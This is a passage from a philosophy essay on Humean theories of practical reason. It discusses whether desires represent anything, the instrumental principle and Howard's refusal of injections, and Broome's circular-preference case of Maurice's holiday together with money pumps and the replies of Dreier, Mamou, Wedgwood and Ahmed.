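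This explains the feeling well, although it doesn't by itself show that reason has no part in the struggle. It also gives calm passions no special authority. Hume lists resentment among both the calm instincts and the violent passions, and a man who quietly plans his revenge for twenty years has strength of mind in Hume's sense.

Calm passions also help Hume explain why the man with the finger horrifies most people. They care about others steadily and without much agitation, and he evidently doesn't. They can call him mad, meaning that his passions are wildly unlike other people's, and they can also call him vicious. In a passage quoted in *The Argument of Foundations I*, Hume argues that morality doesn't come from reason, because morality influences what people feel and do, and reason alone never does. He traces morality instead to the approval and disapproval that people feel when they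 consider someone's character. So a Humean can condemn the man as strongly as anyone, but she can't say that he has reasoned badly.

A realist about value will think this leaves something out, because if the man asks why he should care about other people's disapproval, Hume can only point to passions the man may not have. But calling the man irrational might not persuade him either, and Hume could fairly reply that doing so strengthens the criticism only if the man has made a mistake.

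### Do wants represent anything?

Hume's claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept as he states it. He compares being angry to being more than five feet tall, but people are angry at someone or about something, and height isn't about anything. A desire for a persimmon differs from a desire for a plum in being about persimmons.

Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, tries to recover Hume's reasons for the claim, which are less obvious than they once were. Hume thought of ideas as something like pictures, which are about the things they resemble and come from. He then had to explain why one picture of a golden mountain is a belief and another a mere fancy. The difference couldn't be in what the picture shows, because, as Millgram points out, writing "belief" across the sky of a landscape only produces a picture of a landscape with writing in its sky. So Hume said that beliefs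 are brighter than imaginings, or have more "vivacity", and that memories are brighter still.

Desires don't fall anywhere on this scale of brightness. A belief that it is raining doesn't become a desire for rain as it grows stronger, nor does a desire for rain become a belief that it is raining as it fades. If mental pictures differ in kind only by their brightness, desires can't be pictures. On Millgram's reading, this is why Hume thought desires represent nothing.

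Philosophers no longer accept the picture theory. Hume himself admitted in an appendix to the *Treatise* that he had been wrong to treat brightness as the only difference between two ideas of the same object. Millgram concludes that modern Humeans can't simply borrow the argument, because philosophers have abandoned the theory that made its premises look natural.

On one rival account, called the guise of the good, to want a thing is to see it as good in some way. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, describes a teacher who wants to go to the beach on the first warm day of the summer term. The desire appears as the thought that spending the day there would be good because it would be pleasant. That thought could be false. If wanting involves such thoughts, then wants do represent something, and the third step of the argument is false.

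Wallace doesn't think that the thought amounts to a belief. People can entertain thoughts that they don't accept, and the teacher may go to the beach without accepting that its pleasures give him any reason to skip his class. Wallace also thinks that an embittered person can find an action attractive because it would be bad, and choose it for that reason. Such a person doesn't believe that the action is good, even though it appeals to him.

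This makes the objection to Hume less damaging than it first looks. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. The appearance is misleading, but having it doesn't make her irrational. Similarly, a man's desire for revenge might make it seem sweet even though he knows it won't be, and he would be open to criticism only if he trusted the appearance. Also, when someone wants a thing for its own sake, the appearance can be false only if there is a fact about whether the thing is good, and realists and their opponents disagree about whether there are such facts. So the guise of the good undermines Hume's proof that ends lie outside reason without proving that they lie within it.

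### Direction of fit

A Humean can grant that desires represent things and still try to defend the claim that ends lie outside reason by appealing to what philosophers call direction of fit. People are supposed to change their beliefs to fit the world, whereas they try to change the world to fit their desires. Beliefs are therefore like a surveyor's map of a house, and desires are like an architect's plan for it. If both show four windows and the house has three, the surveyor corrects the map, but the builder adds a window. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* examines this distinction as one of the steps in Michael Smith's defense of the Humean theory of motivation.

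With this distinction, we can accept that wanting a persimmon, unlike being tall, is about something. But the desire doesn't describe persimmons, so it can't describe them wrongly. Similarly, a woman who wants peace during a war is not thereby mistaken about anything. Hume seems right, at least, that no discovery about the world can show a basic desire to be *false*.

Even if desires can't be true or false, they might still be unreasonable. A building plan in which the staircase ends at a blank wall isn't a false description of anything, but the client can rightly complain about it. Intentions raise the same problem. They have the same direction of fit as desires, since people carry them out by changing the world. Yet if a woman intends to spend all of Christmas Day in Oslo and also all of it in Lima, and knows that she can't do both, most people would call her irrational without looking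 for a false belief.

So the distinction replaces the claim that passions represent nothing, but the argument then depends more heavily on the claim that reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood. Hume doesn't defend this claim in a way that would persuade an opponent. Millgram observes that someone who believes in practical reasoning will call it a third kind of reasoning, beside the two Hume recognizes, and say that it includes arriving correctly at new desires and intentions. Millgram also asks why a state of mind can't both respond to the world and guide action, as emotions seem to do. A walker's fear of a bull responds to the danger and also makes her climb the fence. If she knows the bull is stuffed, her fear doesn't fit its object, whatever it makes her do.

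The example of the bull supports Hume's critics more on emotions than on ends. People know roughly what makes a bull dangerous, so they can check whether fear of a particular bull is warranted. But they have no agreed way to check whether being envied, or eating ice cream, is worth wanting, and Hume's opponents still have to provide one.

### If reason doesn't bind us to ends, can it bind us to means?

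Suppose a woman wants a persimmon and knows there is one on top of the refrigerator. She has no competing desire, but she doesn't form any desire or intention to fetch it. She believes nothing false, so by Hume's argument she isn't unreasonable. Millgram's case is awkward for anyone who holds that reason assesses means but not ends, because the woman fails to pursue the means to her own end.

Korsgaard has pressed this difficulty since the 1980s. In a passage quoted in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, she imagines a being who can work out the means to her ends but isn't motivated by what she works out. Hume's exceptions don't cover this being, because they are for people who are wrong about the means, and she is right about them. Korsgaard's later paper *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* concludes more generally that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends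 unless there are principles that direct us to adopt certain ends.

An example shows why someone might think so. A friend tells Ruth that she ought to catch the 9.15 because she wants to be in Leeds by noon. On the Humean view, Ruth's desire to be in Leeds is only a fact about her, neither rational nor irrational. It is then unclear why she *ought* to catch the train. If the friend replies that everyone rationally ought to pursue whatever they want, the friend faces the problem that Wallace and Kiesewetter raised. She has accepted one rational requirement that doesn't depend on anyone's desires, so she needs a reason for rejecting such requirements about ends.

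Korsgaard's second complaint is that Hume makes it impossible to be irrational about means. Her example is Howard, whose story Sinhababu (2011) quotes in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*. Howard is in his thirties and will die by fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding the needle, but he refuses because he has a horror of injections. If a person's end is whatever he wants most, and his actions reveal what he wants most, then Howard's end is to avoid the injections, and refusing them is an excellent means to it. By the same reasoning, everyone takes effective means to their ends, whatever they do.

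A rule can't guide people if it is impossible to break. *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* compares the Humean's rule, as its critics see it, to the king in Saint-Exupéry's story who commands only what is going to happen anyway. Korsgaard makes the same point about ordinary advice. If people automatically do whatever they see will serve their ends, then "you ought to see a dentist" is only a prediction that you would go if you understood what the visit would achieve.

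Millgram responds that Hume accepted all this. Millgram argues that the Hume of the *Treatise* was not a Humean in the modern sense, because he thought there was no such thing as practical reasoning. If reason only discovers truth and falsehood, it can't endorse or oppose any motive, including the motive to fetch a persimmon. People usually do come to want what they see as a means, but that is just how they are built, and someone built differently wouldn't be making a mistake. On this reading, the being Korsgaard imagines has practical rationality exactly right. Millgram adds that this reading suits Hume's metaphor, since it would be odd for a slave to tell his masters which further desires they had to adopt.

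Hume's text strongly supports this reading, especially where he says that only the judgment is unreasonable, but the reading remains disputed. Radcliffe (2020), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, argues that Hume did hold an instrumental theory of practical reasoning, and Millgram himself finds passages with an instrumentalist cast in Hume's later *Enquiry*. The dispute matters beyond the history of philosophy because it affects whether anyone can comfortably hold the view named after Hume. According to *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998), Hume's arguments against every sort of practical reason can be rebuilt from assumptions central to the modern view. If so, a modern Humean can't avoid those arguments by rejecting Hume's theory of mental pictures.

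### How a Humean can reply

Sinhababu answers the complaint about Howard with Hume's psychology. Hume noticed that a good thing arouses a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is far off. Sinhababu attributes this difference to how vividly we imagine the thing. So a desire has a standing strength, which Howard's keeps even while he is asleep, and a force at the moment of action, which vivid images can increase. Sinhababu proposes that this momentary force explains what people do, while the standing strength determines what it is rational for them to do.

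To use invented numbers, Howard's standing desire to live past fifty might have a strength of 10 and his standing aversion to injections a strength of 4. When he sees the needle in the clinic, his aversion triples to 12 while his desire for a long life stays at 10, so he walks out. He acts irrationally because his standing desire to live is stronger than his standing aversion. This gives a Humean a rule that people can break, and the rule depends on the strength of a person's own standing desires, as a Humean should want. If Howard's standing aversion had been 11, Sinhababu's theory would have counted the same refusal as rational.

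The reply is less successful at explaining why Howard *ought* to follow his standing desires. Sinhababu relies on ordinary speech, in which people say that a sleeping smoker wants to quit more than he wants to smoke. Howard could agree with that description and still ask, in the clinic, why the desires he has when he is calm should decide what he does. Hume wouldn't have told him that they should. He said that choosing an acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to reason, so a Humean who calls Howard irrational disagrees with Hume.

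Finlay defends the more radical position that no rule of reason about means exists. He argues that, to be plausible, such a rule would have to let people choose between intending what they believe to be the necessary means and no longer intending the end. A man who sets out to give his wife a sapphire ring, and finds that he could get one only by stealing it, should give up the plan. Finlay then argues that nobody can break this rule, because intending an end already includes intending whatever one believes it requires. If a man intends to spot the kitten on the dark floor, and believes that he has to turn on the light to do so, then he intends to turn on the light. If he doesn't intend to turn it on, he has given up on spotting the kitten. Similarly, Finlay says that a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette has dropped the resolution at that moment, although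 he may still wish he could keep it.

This is convincing about people overcome by terror or craving, but less so about the would-be medical student from the discussion of means and ends. She has told everyone that she is going to be a doctor and has been looking at apartments near the school. She knows that she can't get in without the exam and that registration closes on Friday, but she still hasn't formed an intention to register. Finlay has to say either that she no longer intends to go or that the exam has slipped her mind. Perhaps one of these is always true, but he seems to be inferring her state of mind from his theory.

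A Humean can do better by keeping Finlay's statement of the rule and allowing that people sometimes break it. Since the student can satisfy the rule by giving up medicine, it gives her end no authority that needs explaining, and Ruth's friend no longer has to show that there is some reason to be in Leeds. Ruth can comply by staying at home. Wallace gives independent grounds for separating the rule from any approval of the end. People show great skill in pursuing ends that they don't endorse, he notes, and his example is the talent that many of us have for procrastinating. (Wallace is no ally on the psychology, since he thinks that explaining such cases takes a capacity for choice over and above belief and desire.)

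The reply blocks the step from means to ends that Korsgaard describes, because it treats the rule about means as one more coherence requirement. But it doesn't explain why a person's intentions and beliefs ought to fit together, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* argues that the rule about means has difficulties of its own. *Practical Nihilism* suggests that accepting norms only about means is unstable in any case, so a philosopher must either accept norms about ends too or reject all norms. Korsgaard takes that as a reason to accept norms about ends, but it is equally a reason to reject all norms if that position is tenable, and on Millgram's reading Hume held it.

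Calling the student who won't register and won't give up medicine irrational also means giving up Hume's proof that ends lie outside reason. The proof assumes that reason only discovers truth and falsehood, and she need not believe anything false. Most modern Humeans do call her irrational, so they need another argument for leaving ends out. They can still say, with Hume, that if the man with the finger has his facts straight and cares about nothing else, no fact about fingers, planets or what causes what will show him that he is wrong. A critic who calls him irrational has to defend the claim that the world is worth more than a scratch even to someone who doesn't care about the world, and Hume's argument doesn't show that this claim is indefensible.

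## Maurice's holiday and preferences that run in a circle

Most modern Humeans think that rationality requires preferences to be coherent. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, calls them moderate Humeans, as distinct from extreme Humeans, who think that rationality allows any combination of preferences. He argues that the moderate position is untenable.

His argument concerns a man called Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. The example first appeared in Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, Maurice prefers Rome. Given a choice between staying at home and Rome, he prefers home. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he prefers mountaineering. His preferences run in a circle, which violates transitivity.

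### The money pump

The usual argument against preferences like these is that a trader could use them to take Maurice's money through a series of trades, which philosophers call a money pump. Suppose a travel agent has given Maurice a free place on a mountaineering trip, and he would pay at least $10 to swap any holiday for one he prefers. The agent then makes him three offers.

| Offer | Maurice gives up | Maurice gets | Total paid |
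|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mountaineering | Rome | $10 |
| 2 | Rome | Home | $20 |
| 3 | Home | Mountaineering | $30 |

Maurice accepts each offer because he prefers what he gets to what he gives up. He ends up with the same place on the mountaineering trip that he started with, but $30 poorer, and he will keep paying if the agent keeps calling.

The pump works only if the agent can come back with new offers and Maurice's preferences stay the same while he trades. Maurice also has to be short-sighted. If he knew about all three offers in advance, he could see where they led and turn one down. So a defender of circular preferences might say the pump shows only the danger of trading without looking ahead.

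Looking ahead may not help, though. In *Rational choice*, Ahmed describes a money pump that Wlodek Rabinowicz designed for a victim who knows all the offers in advance. To apply it to Maurice, suppose he starts with no booking, so he will stay at home unless he trades. Each morning from Monday to Wednesday, the agent will offer him one exchange for $10: mountaineering if he is due to stay at home, Rome if he is due to go mountaineering, or home if he is due to go to Rome. Maurice knows this, and he cares only about what he has on Wednesday afternoon, which depends on how many times he trades.

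| Number of trades | Where he spends his holiday | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Home | $0 |
| 1 | Mountaineering | $10 |
| 2 | Rome | $20 |
| 3 | Home | $30 |

As long as $10 is too little to change his mind about the holidays, Maurice prefers each line of the table to the one above it. He can reason backward from the last day. On Wednesday a trade will move him down one line whatever he has, so he will trade. On Tuesday he knows he will trade on Wednesday, so he trades then too, because he will finish one line lower than if he didn't. The same reasoning applies on Monday. He trades three times and pays $30 to stay at home, which he could have done for free.

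This version needs only three offers, all announced beforehand. It still assumes that Maurice trusts his predictions about his later choices, and that he decides each morning by comparing only the outcome he will reach if he trades with the one he will reach if he doesn't. Ahmed rejects the second assumption, for reasons that depend on his own account of rational choice.

Few people will ever meet such an agent, but the pump is meant to reveal a fault, if it is one, that Maurice would have even if nobody exploited it to take $30 from him. He acts on his own preferences at every step, and they lead him to an outcome he thinks is worse than one he could have had.

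### Maurice's defence

Maurice can deny that his preferences run in a circle. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains that Maurice would look like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay at home, and he doesn't want to look like one. Nobody would call him a coward for turning down Rome. So "staying at home" describes two outcomes, one in which he has refused Rome and one in which he has refused the mountains. Maurice likes a quiet week at home best, then Rome, then mountaineering, and then a week at home looking like a coward. That ranking is transitive.

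People often defend themselves in this way, and they are often right to. Mamou repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples she takes the small one, because it would be rude to take the big one. If we describe her options only by the fruit she takes, her preferences run in a circle. Hardly anyone would call her irrational, because she cares about politeness as well as fruit, and taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves the host with the small one.

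Whether the defence also protects Maurice from the travel agent depends on when staying at home makes him look like a coward. Suppose it does whenever he could have gone mountaineering at any point. Then he knows on Monday that staying at home will be embarrassing, and of the holidays he can get, he likes Rome best and home least. He trades twice and stops at Rome, so he pays $20 but ends up with the holiday he wants.

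Now suppose that home is embarrassing only when the alternative is mountaineering. The simpler pump can still take his money if he doesn't foresee the third offer. He has paid to get out of Rome and is looking forward to his quiet week when the agent rings to offer him the mountains. Refusing would now be cowardly, so he pays another $10 to go. He has lost $30, but his ranking of the four outcomes is still transitive, because the offer itself made staying home worse. So a person with coherent preferences can lose money in a circle of trades if the offers change what he would be getting.

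### Broome's dilemma

The trouble is that anyone can use Maurice's defence. Suppose Nora prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. When a friend objects, she answers that tea instead of coffee is a different thing from tea instead of cocoa, and that the same goes for the other drinks. She now has three preferences among six outcomes:

- tea instead of coffee over coffee instead of tea;
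- coffee instead of cocoa over cocoa instead of coffee;
- cocoa instead of tea over tea instead of cocoa.

No outcome appears twice in Nora's three preferences, so transitivity doesn't constrain them. It applies only when somebody prefers A to B and that same B to C. She could have reversed any of the three and still obeyed it. Mamou quotes Broome asking, "Where will it all end?" If people may redescribe outcomes however they like, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choices, which Mamou calls the emptiness problem.

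Transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer a quiet week at home to mountaineering, since he prefers the quiet week to Rome and Rome to mountaineering. But he can never choose between the two, because once somebody offers him mountaineering, staying at home means refusing it. Broome concludes that for the Humean, rationality doesn't constrain practical preferences, the ones that can guide a choice.

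Stopping this requires a limit on redescription, and Broome suggests two. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people draw any distinctions they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference makes a preference rational. If looking like a coward is not worth minding, then under the first proposal staying at home is a single outcome for Maurice, and his preferences are circular again. Under the second it can be two outcomes, but he must be indifferent between them, which he can't be while he ranks one above Rome and the other below mountaineering.

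Nora and her friend could use either proposal to settle their argument, but only by asking which differences it is rational to care about, and a Humean holds that reason can't answer that question. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". If she refuses to limit redescription, no preferences can violate transitivity. If she limits it, she accepts that it can be irrational to care about some differences.

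Broome wants only a small concession from the Humean. The Humean could admit that it is irrational to care whether one's tea replaced coffee or cocoa, and still not criticise a man who would let the world be destroyed to save his finger. But the moderate Humean claimed that what people care about is never irrational, and a single exception refutes this. She would also find it hard to explain why it is irrational to care about the coffee or cocoa but not to be indifferent to the world's destruction.

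### Asking Maurice what he cares about

James Dreier, a philosopher who sympathises with Humeanism, offers a way out in *Rational preference* (1996). As Mamou presents it, we can ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home *because* of how the two are related, in his case because refusing the mountains would look cowardly. If he does, his preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed it and didn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, they are irrational.

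On this view it is enough that Maurice minds cowardice, and the critic needn't decide whether it is worth minding. To check that he does mind it, the critic can ask him to compare mountaineering with a quiet week at home in which he hasn't turned down a mountaineering trip. Maurice can never face this choice, because choosing home would mean turning down the trip, but he can say which he would prefer. If he prefers the quiet week, his defence is sincere.

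Mamou doubts that this test identifies the right people. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same three preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails the test, since she would rather ski than stay at home whether or not anyone had offered her Rome. Mamou adds a third traveller, Alanis, who is like Mauricette except that she happens to give the answer that lets Maurice pass. She passes too, but the preference she reports doesn't explain why her preferences run in a circle.

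These cases show that Dreier can't ask everyone the question that suits Maurice, but he can still ask each person about the difference that matters to her. Mauricette distinguishes between visiting Rome with and without the option of having stayed at home, so the critic should ask her to compare those. Mamou foresees this answer and objects that people would then have to compare a great many things they could never choose. But they need to do so only when somebody challenges them, and most people could quickly say why the choice felt different.

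So Dreier shows that transitivity isn't empty for a Humean. Nora violates it if she doesn't really care what her tea replaced and has only made up the distinction to win the argument. Broome is right that no pattern of *choices* breaks the rule, since someone else could make the same choices and care a great deal about the difference. But a Humean should expect that, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already implied that nobody can show Ash is irrational from her behaviour alone. The drawback is that Dreier would have to call Nora rational if she did care about the difference, however silly it is. A moderate Humean can accept this more easily than Broome suggests, since she already says the same about the man with the scratched finger.

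Mamou prefers a different defence. He argues that people who apply decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, always assume that the description of a problem includes everything the person cares about. Maurice may describe his options as three holidays or as four outcomes, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. His preferences are irrational if the list of three is complete, but not if he needs the list of four. Decision theorists can give either verdict, but they have no theory about which list is right. Mamou thinks that moderate Humeans don't need one, because they only ask for consistency once the list is fixed. Broome is therefore asking them to settle a question that comes before the test for consistency.

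The same question arises about an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most participants prefer a programme that will save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the researchers describe the programmes by the number of deaths, most prefer the gamble to a programme under which 400 people will die. Since saving 200 of the 600 leaves 400 dead, critics usually call this pair of answers inconsistent. Mamou points out that they are inconsistent only if participants care solely about how many people live and die. If someone also cared whether a doctor said "saved" or "die", her answers would be consistent.

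Mamou's argument protects the Humean from a purely formal refutation, but someone still has to answer Broome's question of when a description of a person's options is complete. Mamou concedes that opponents of Humeanism might win the argument on that question. Dreier at least answers it, saying that the description is complete when it includes every difference the person cares about.

Some numbers show how Maurice could be consistent even about "home" in general. Mamou uses a theory due to Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of a vague prospect is the average of the more exact prospects it covers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that Maurice values a quiet week at home at 10, Rome at 7, mountaineering at 4, and a week at home looking like a coward at 0. If someone asks him about staying at home without saying what else is on offer, and he thinks it equally likely that he will look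 like a coward or not, then

value of home = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

Maurice ranks plain "home" below Rome and above mountaineering, and these three preferences are transitive. The circle appears only because he also learns from each actual offer which kind of week at home he would have. Mamou says the requirement to take the word "home" at face value is a rule about understanding what people say, and that Maurice can break it without being irrational.

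### Whether a Humean can measure preferences

Humeans often want to use decision theory both to find inconsistencies and to measure how much a person prefers one thing to another, so that they can tell her which risks to take. Wedgwood argues in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that preferences as Humeans understand them don't allow this measurement, and one of his arguments is close to Broome's.

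When Humeans assign numbers to preferences, they usually rely on a representation theorem. It states that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, including transitivity, then we can assign probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. For example, suppose we set the utility of Maurice's best outcome at 10 and his worst at 0. If he is indifferent between Rome for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, Rome must have a utility of 7.

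This method requires the same outcome to appear in many different choices, so Rome for certain has to be the same outcome as Rome won in a lottery. Wedgwood points out that a theorist can't keep this assumption if she also defines every outcome partly by the alternatives the person had when choosing. "Home, when the only alternative was mountaineering" can't be a lottery prize, because someone who chose the lottery had other alternatives. If outcomes are defined this way, the lotteries needed to give Maurice his 10 and his 0 don't exist.

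A Humean can avoid this by describing outcomes in terms of what Maurice cares about. Maurice minds looking like a coward, and a rumour might make him look like one even if he never refused the mountains. "A week at home while my friends think me a coward" could therefore be a prize in a lottery, so the method can assign it a number. Philip Pettit, whom Mamou discusses, similarly holds that people are moved by the properties an outcome would have. The solution fails only for somebody who cares about the set of alternatives itself and about nothing that follows from it.

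In Wedgwood's own example, which doesn't involve cowardice, someone is choosing between a career in the army and one in the church. They are so different that she can't say that either is better or that they are equally good, and she would be willing to take either. Then a third option appears, the same army career with $500 more pay. She now rules out the original army job, but the church is still acceptable to her. Wedgwood considers the view that preferring one option to another means being willing to choose only the first if you choose either of them. On that view, she prefers the church to the original army job only when the better-paid job is available, so no fixed set of utilities can represent her preferences.

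The example is a convincing argument against defining preference by choice, but it doesn't show that she ever came to prefer the church to the original army job. She rules out the badly paid army job because a better-paid one is available, and the church plays no part in that decision. If we take her preferences to be a ranking that explains her choices, they stay the same throughout.

Wedgwood then argues that such a ranking can't consist of likings, because likings can conflict without irrationality. Someone can like a friend's company because the friend is witty and dislike it because the friend is heartless. If the ranking consists of beliefs about what is better, those beliefs should guide her choices in proportion to her confidence in them. Someone who thinks an option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 should treat it as worth 5. Her preferences would then satisfy the axioms, but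 only because they follow her estimates of how *good* things are. Wedgwood concludes that rational people maximize expected goodness, or what he calls choiceworthiness, and that preferences are unnecessary to the theory.

A Humean should resist this last step. After considering everything that matters to her, Ash can settle that she wants to stop for ice cream more than she wants to walk on. This preference is more than a liking, because it takes her other wants into account, and it comes before the choice. It need not include a belief that stopping is better in any sense that Bryce could dispute. Wedgwood thinks that theorists who appeal to such all-things-considered evaluations haven't explained how they differ from beliefs about value. But his argument doesn't rule out a difference, and he needs to give a similar explanation of choiceworthiness. He admits that it isn't any familiar kind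 of goodness, and that it too depends on which alternatives are available and sometimes fails to rank two options.

He has a stronger case when he doubts that there is one precise number for how much a person wants each thing. The theorem works only for someone who has preferences about infinitely many prospects, and no human being does. Wedgwood notes that even its defenders now require only that a person's actual preferences could be extended to such a complete set, and there may be many ways of extending them. A Humean may therefore have to give up exact utilities, but she could still object to Nora's circular preferences, which involve no numbers.

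### Circles that do no harm

Broome, Dreier and Wedgwood's opponents all assume that a real circle of preferences, one that no redescription removes, is irrational. Ahmed disagrees. He wants an account of rationality that could persuade the people who fall short of it. In his view, if someone is irrational, we should be able to show her, by her own standards and without new information, that something is wrong with how she chooses. Ahmed admits that this view of rationality is open to question, and a realist about value will certainly question it, but it suits a Humean well.

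His definition uses decision trees, diagrams of a series of choices. In one example, a diner chooses between two restaurants and then chooses from the menu. One restaurant serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches, and the other serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. If she could pick from all four dishes at once, she would take only the salad, but she goes to the restaurant that doesn't serve it. Nothing outside her control kept her from the salad, so she can see that she chose badly.

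To state this generally, let T be a decision tree and let T\* be the set of all the outcomes it could lead to. Let C(T\*) be the outcomes that the person would be willing to take if she could choose directly from that whole set. Finally, let C\*(T) be the outcomes she might actually reach by making her own choices at each stage of the tree. According to Ahmed, her way of choosing is rational if and only if, for every tree T,

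C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*).

In words, her choices never lead her to an outcome that she wouldn't have accepted from everything available at the start.

Ahmed illustrates a failure with a guest at a party. The guest would choose one glass of wine if he could pick from none, one or two, but he takes the larger amount whenever he has only two options. The host offers him a glass and, if he accepts, offers another. Once he has accepted the first, he has to choose between one glass and two, so he takes two. He therefore ends up with either none or two, and never the one glass he wanted.

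If the guest can foresee this, he will accept the host's offer to limit him to one glass. He was always free to stop after one, so he needs the limit only because of how he chooses. An observer can therefore explain his problem to him without having any opinion about how much people ought to drink.

As long as the guest keeps these tastes about amounts of wine, no strategy will get him the single glass at this party, so his fault is also not just in how he pursues what he wants. Ahmed concludes that even if rationality only requires suiting means to ends, some *combinations* of ends are irrational, because no means could suit them. This is still a coherence requirement, so it doesn't condemn wanting one glass or wanting two.

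Circular preferences don't always cause trouble of this sort. Ahmed imagines someone who will accept a little more pain for a little more money, but won't accept a lot more pain for a lot more money. He writes (x, y) for an outcome in which the person has x dollars and suffers y volts. The person weakly prefers one outcome to another, meaning that he would be willing to take it over the other, if the cube root of the extra dollars is at least as great as the number of extra volts. Consider three outcomes:

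z₀ = (0, 0), z₁ = (2, 1), z₂ = (4, 2).

Moving from z₀ to z₁ brings two more dollars and one more volt. The cube root of 2 is about 1.26, which is more than 1, so he prefers z₁ to z₀. Moving from z₁ to z₂ brings the same increases, so he prefers z₂ to z₁. But moving from z₀ straight to z₂ brings four dollars and two volts. The cube root of 4 is about 1.59, which is less than 2, so he prefers z₀ to z₂, and his preferences run in a circle.

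Now suppose that an experimenter twice offers him two dollars for one more volt. He will end up at z₁ or z₂. In a straight comparison, he prefers z₂ to z₁ and z₀ to z₂, so either way there is an outcome he likes better. Ahmed argues that whether this leaves him dissatisfied depends on what he would have chosen if offered all three outcomes at once. If he would have been happy with either z₁ or z₂, he has reached an outcome he was willing to accept from the beginning, and he has no reason to wish he had chosen differently or to ask anyone to restrain him.

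If he would have accepted only z₂ from the three, he is irrational by Ahmed's definition. Suppose the experimenter first makes him choose between two envelopes, one containing a choice of z₀ or z₂ and the other a choice of z₀ or z₁. He will take z₀ from the first and z₁ from the second, so he can't get z₂, the only outcome he would have accepted from all three. The same is true of any circle of three. If the person would accept only one outcome from the full set, someone can arrange the choices so that he never gets it. If he would accept two or all three, every arrangement leaves him able to get one of them.

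This gives Maurice another defence, one that doesn't involve cowardice. If he would be content with either Rome or mountaineering when all three holidays are on offer, his circular preferences are harmless. This also explains why Ahmed thinks foresight lets Maurice escape the pump. Of the four outcomes in that pump, Maurice would presumably accept any except staying at home $30 poorer. He can avoid that outcome by refusing to trade on Monday, because he will then have time for at most two trades. Reasoning backwards from Wednesday, he would trade on Monday because he prefers the outcome of three trades to that of two. Ahmed answers that Maurice should ask which of these outcomes he would accept from everything he could still get, rather than compare them as if they were the only two.

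Ahmed applies the same reasoning to an imaginary man called the self-torturer. Once a week for 100 weeks, someone offers this man $10,000 for a permanent increase in pain that is too small to notice. Each offer seems worth taking, but if he takes them all he becomes a millionaire in constant agony, which he would never have chosen at the start. Ahmed thinks the man's preferences, which critics usually blame, are quite natural and may be rational. He thinks the mistake is to decide each week by comparing only the next two levels. At some point the man must refuse an offer he would have accepted by itself. Ahmed's definition doesn't determine when, and several stopping points may be equally defensible.

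Many people will think Ahmed is too lenient with Maurice, since it does seem odd to take z₂ over z₁, and z₁ over z₀, and then to turn down z₂ for z₀. Ahmed agrees that such behaviour can be odd, but he denies that this gives the person any reason to change. His argument succeeds against the claim that circular preferences always defeat the purposes of the person who has them. A philosopher who thinks that preferences should reflect how good things are can still object that no outcome can be better than itself. But that objection assumes there are facts about what is good, so it won't persuade someone who doesn't believe in such facts.

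Ahmed's definition also doesn't settle Broome's question about descriptions. It compares what the party guest reaches in stages with what he would have chosen from a single menu, so "two glasses" has to be the same outcome in both. Suppose the guest says that a second glass is a different outcome once he has had the first than it was when he considered all the options in advance. If he may say so whenever he likes, nobody can show him a case in which he fails to get what he wanted. Like Dreier, Ahmed has to rely on what the guest cares about. If the guest would be glad of the host's limit and regrets the second glass in the morning, he doesn't really think of it as a different outcome.

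### Whether people regard their own breaches as mistakes

Ahmed takes his idea of rationality partly from the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls behaviour irrational if one can hope to change it by explaining the theory to the person. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran an experiment of this kind in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They described several axioms of decision theory to participants in abstract terms and gave them a monetary incentive to report which ones they wanted their own decisions to satisfy. The participants then made choices between lotteries that could break the axioms they had endorsed. When that happened, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them change either their choice of lottery or their endorsement of the axiom (*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, 2026).

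The study covered six axioms, including transitivity. The online appendix reports that 60.0% of participants endorsed all six, 17.3% endorsed five, and 3.6% endorsed none, which works out to an average of about five. People sometimes agree to any rule that sounds official, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included six control axioms. Participants endorsed fewer than one of these on average, and 64.5% endorsed none. The percentages fit a sample of about 110 people, so each could easily have been a few points higher or lower.

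The appendix also relates participants' answers about independence to how well they understood the material. Independence is the axiom that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble that might give you A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give you B. Participants with higher understanding scores were more likely to endorse independence and less likely to endorse its control. This makes it less plausible that people endorse the axioms only out of confusion.

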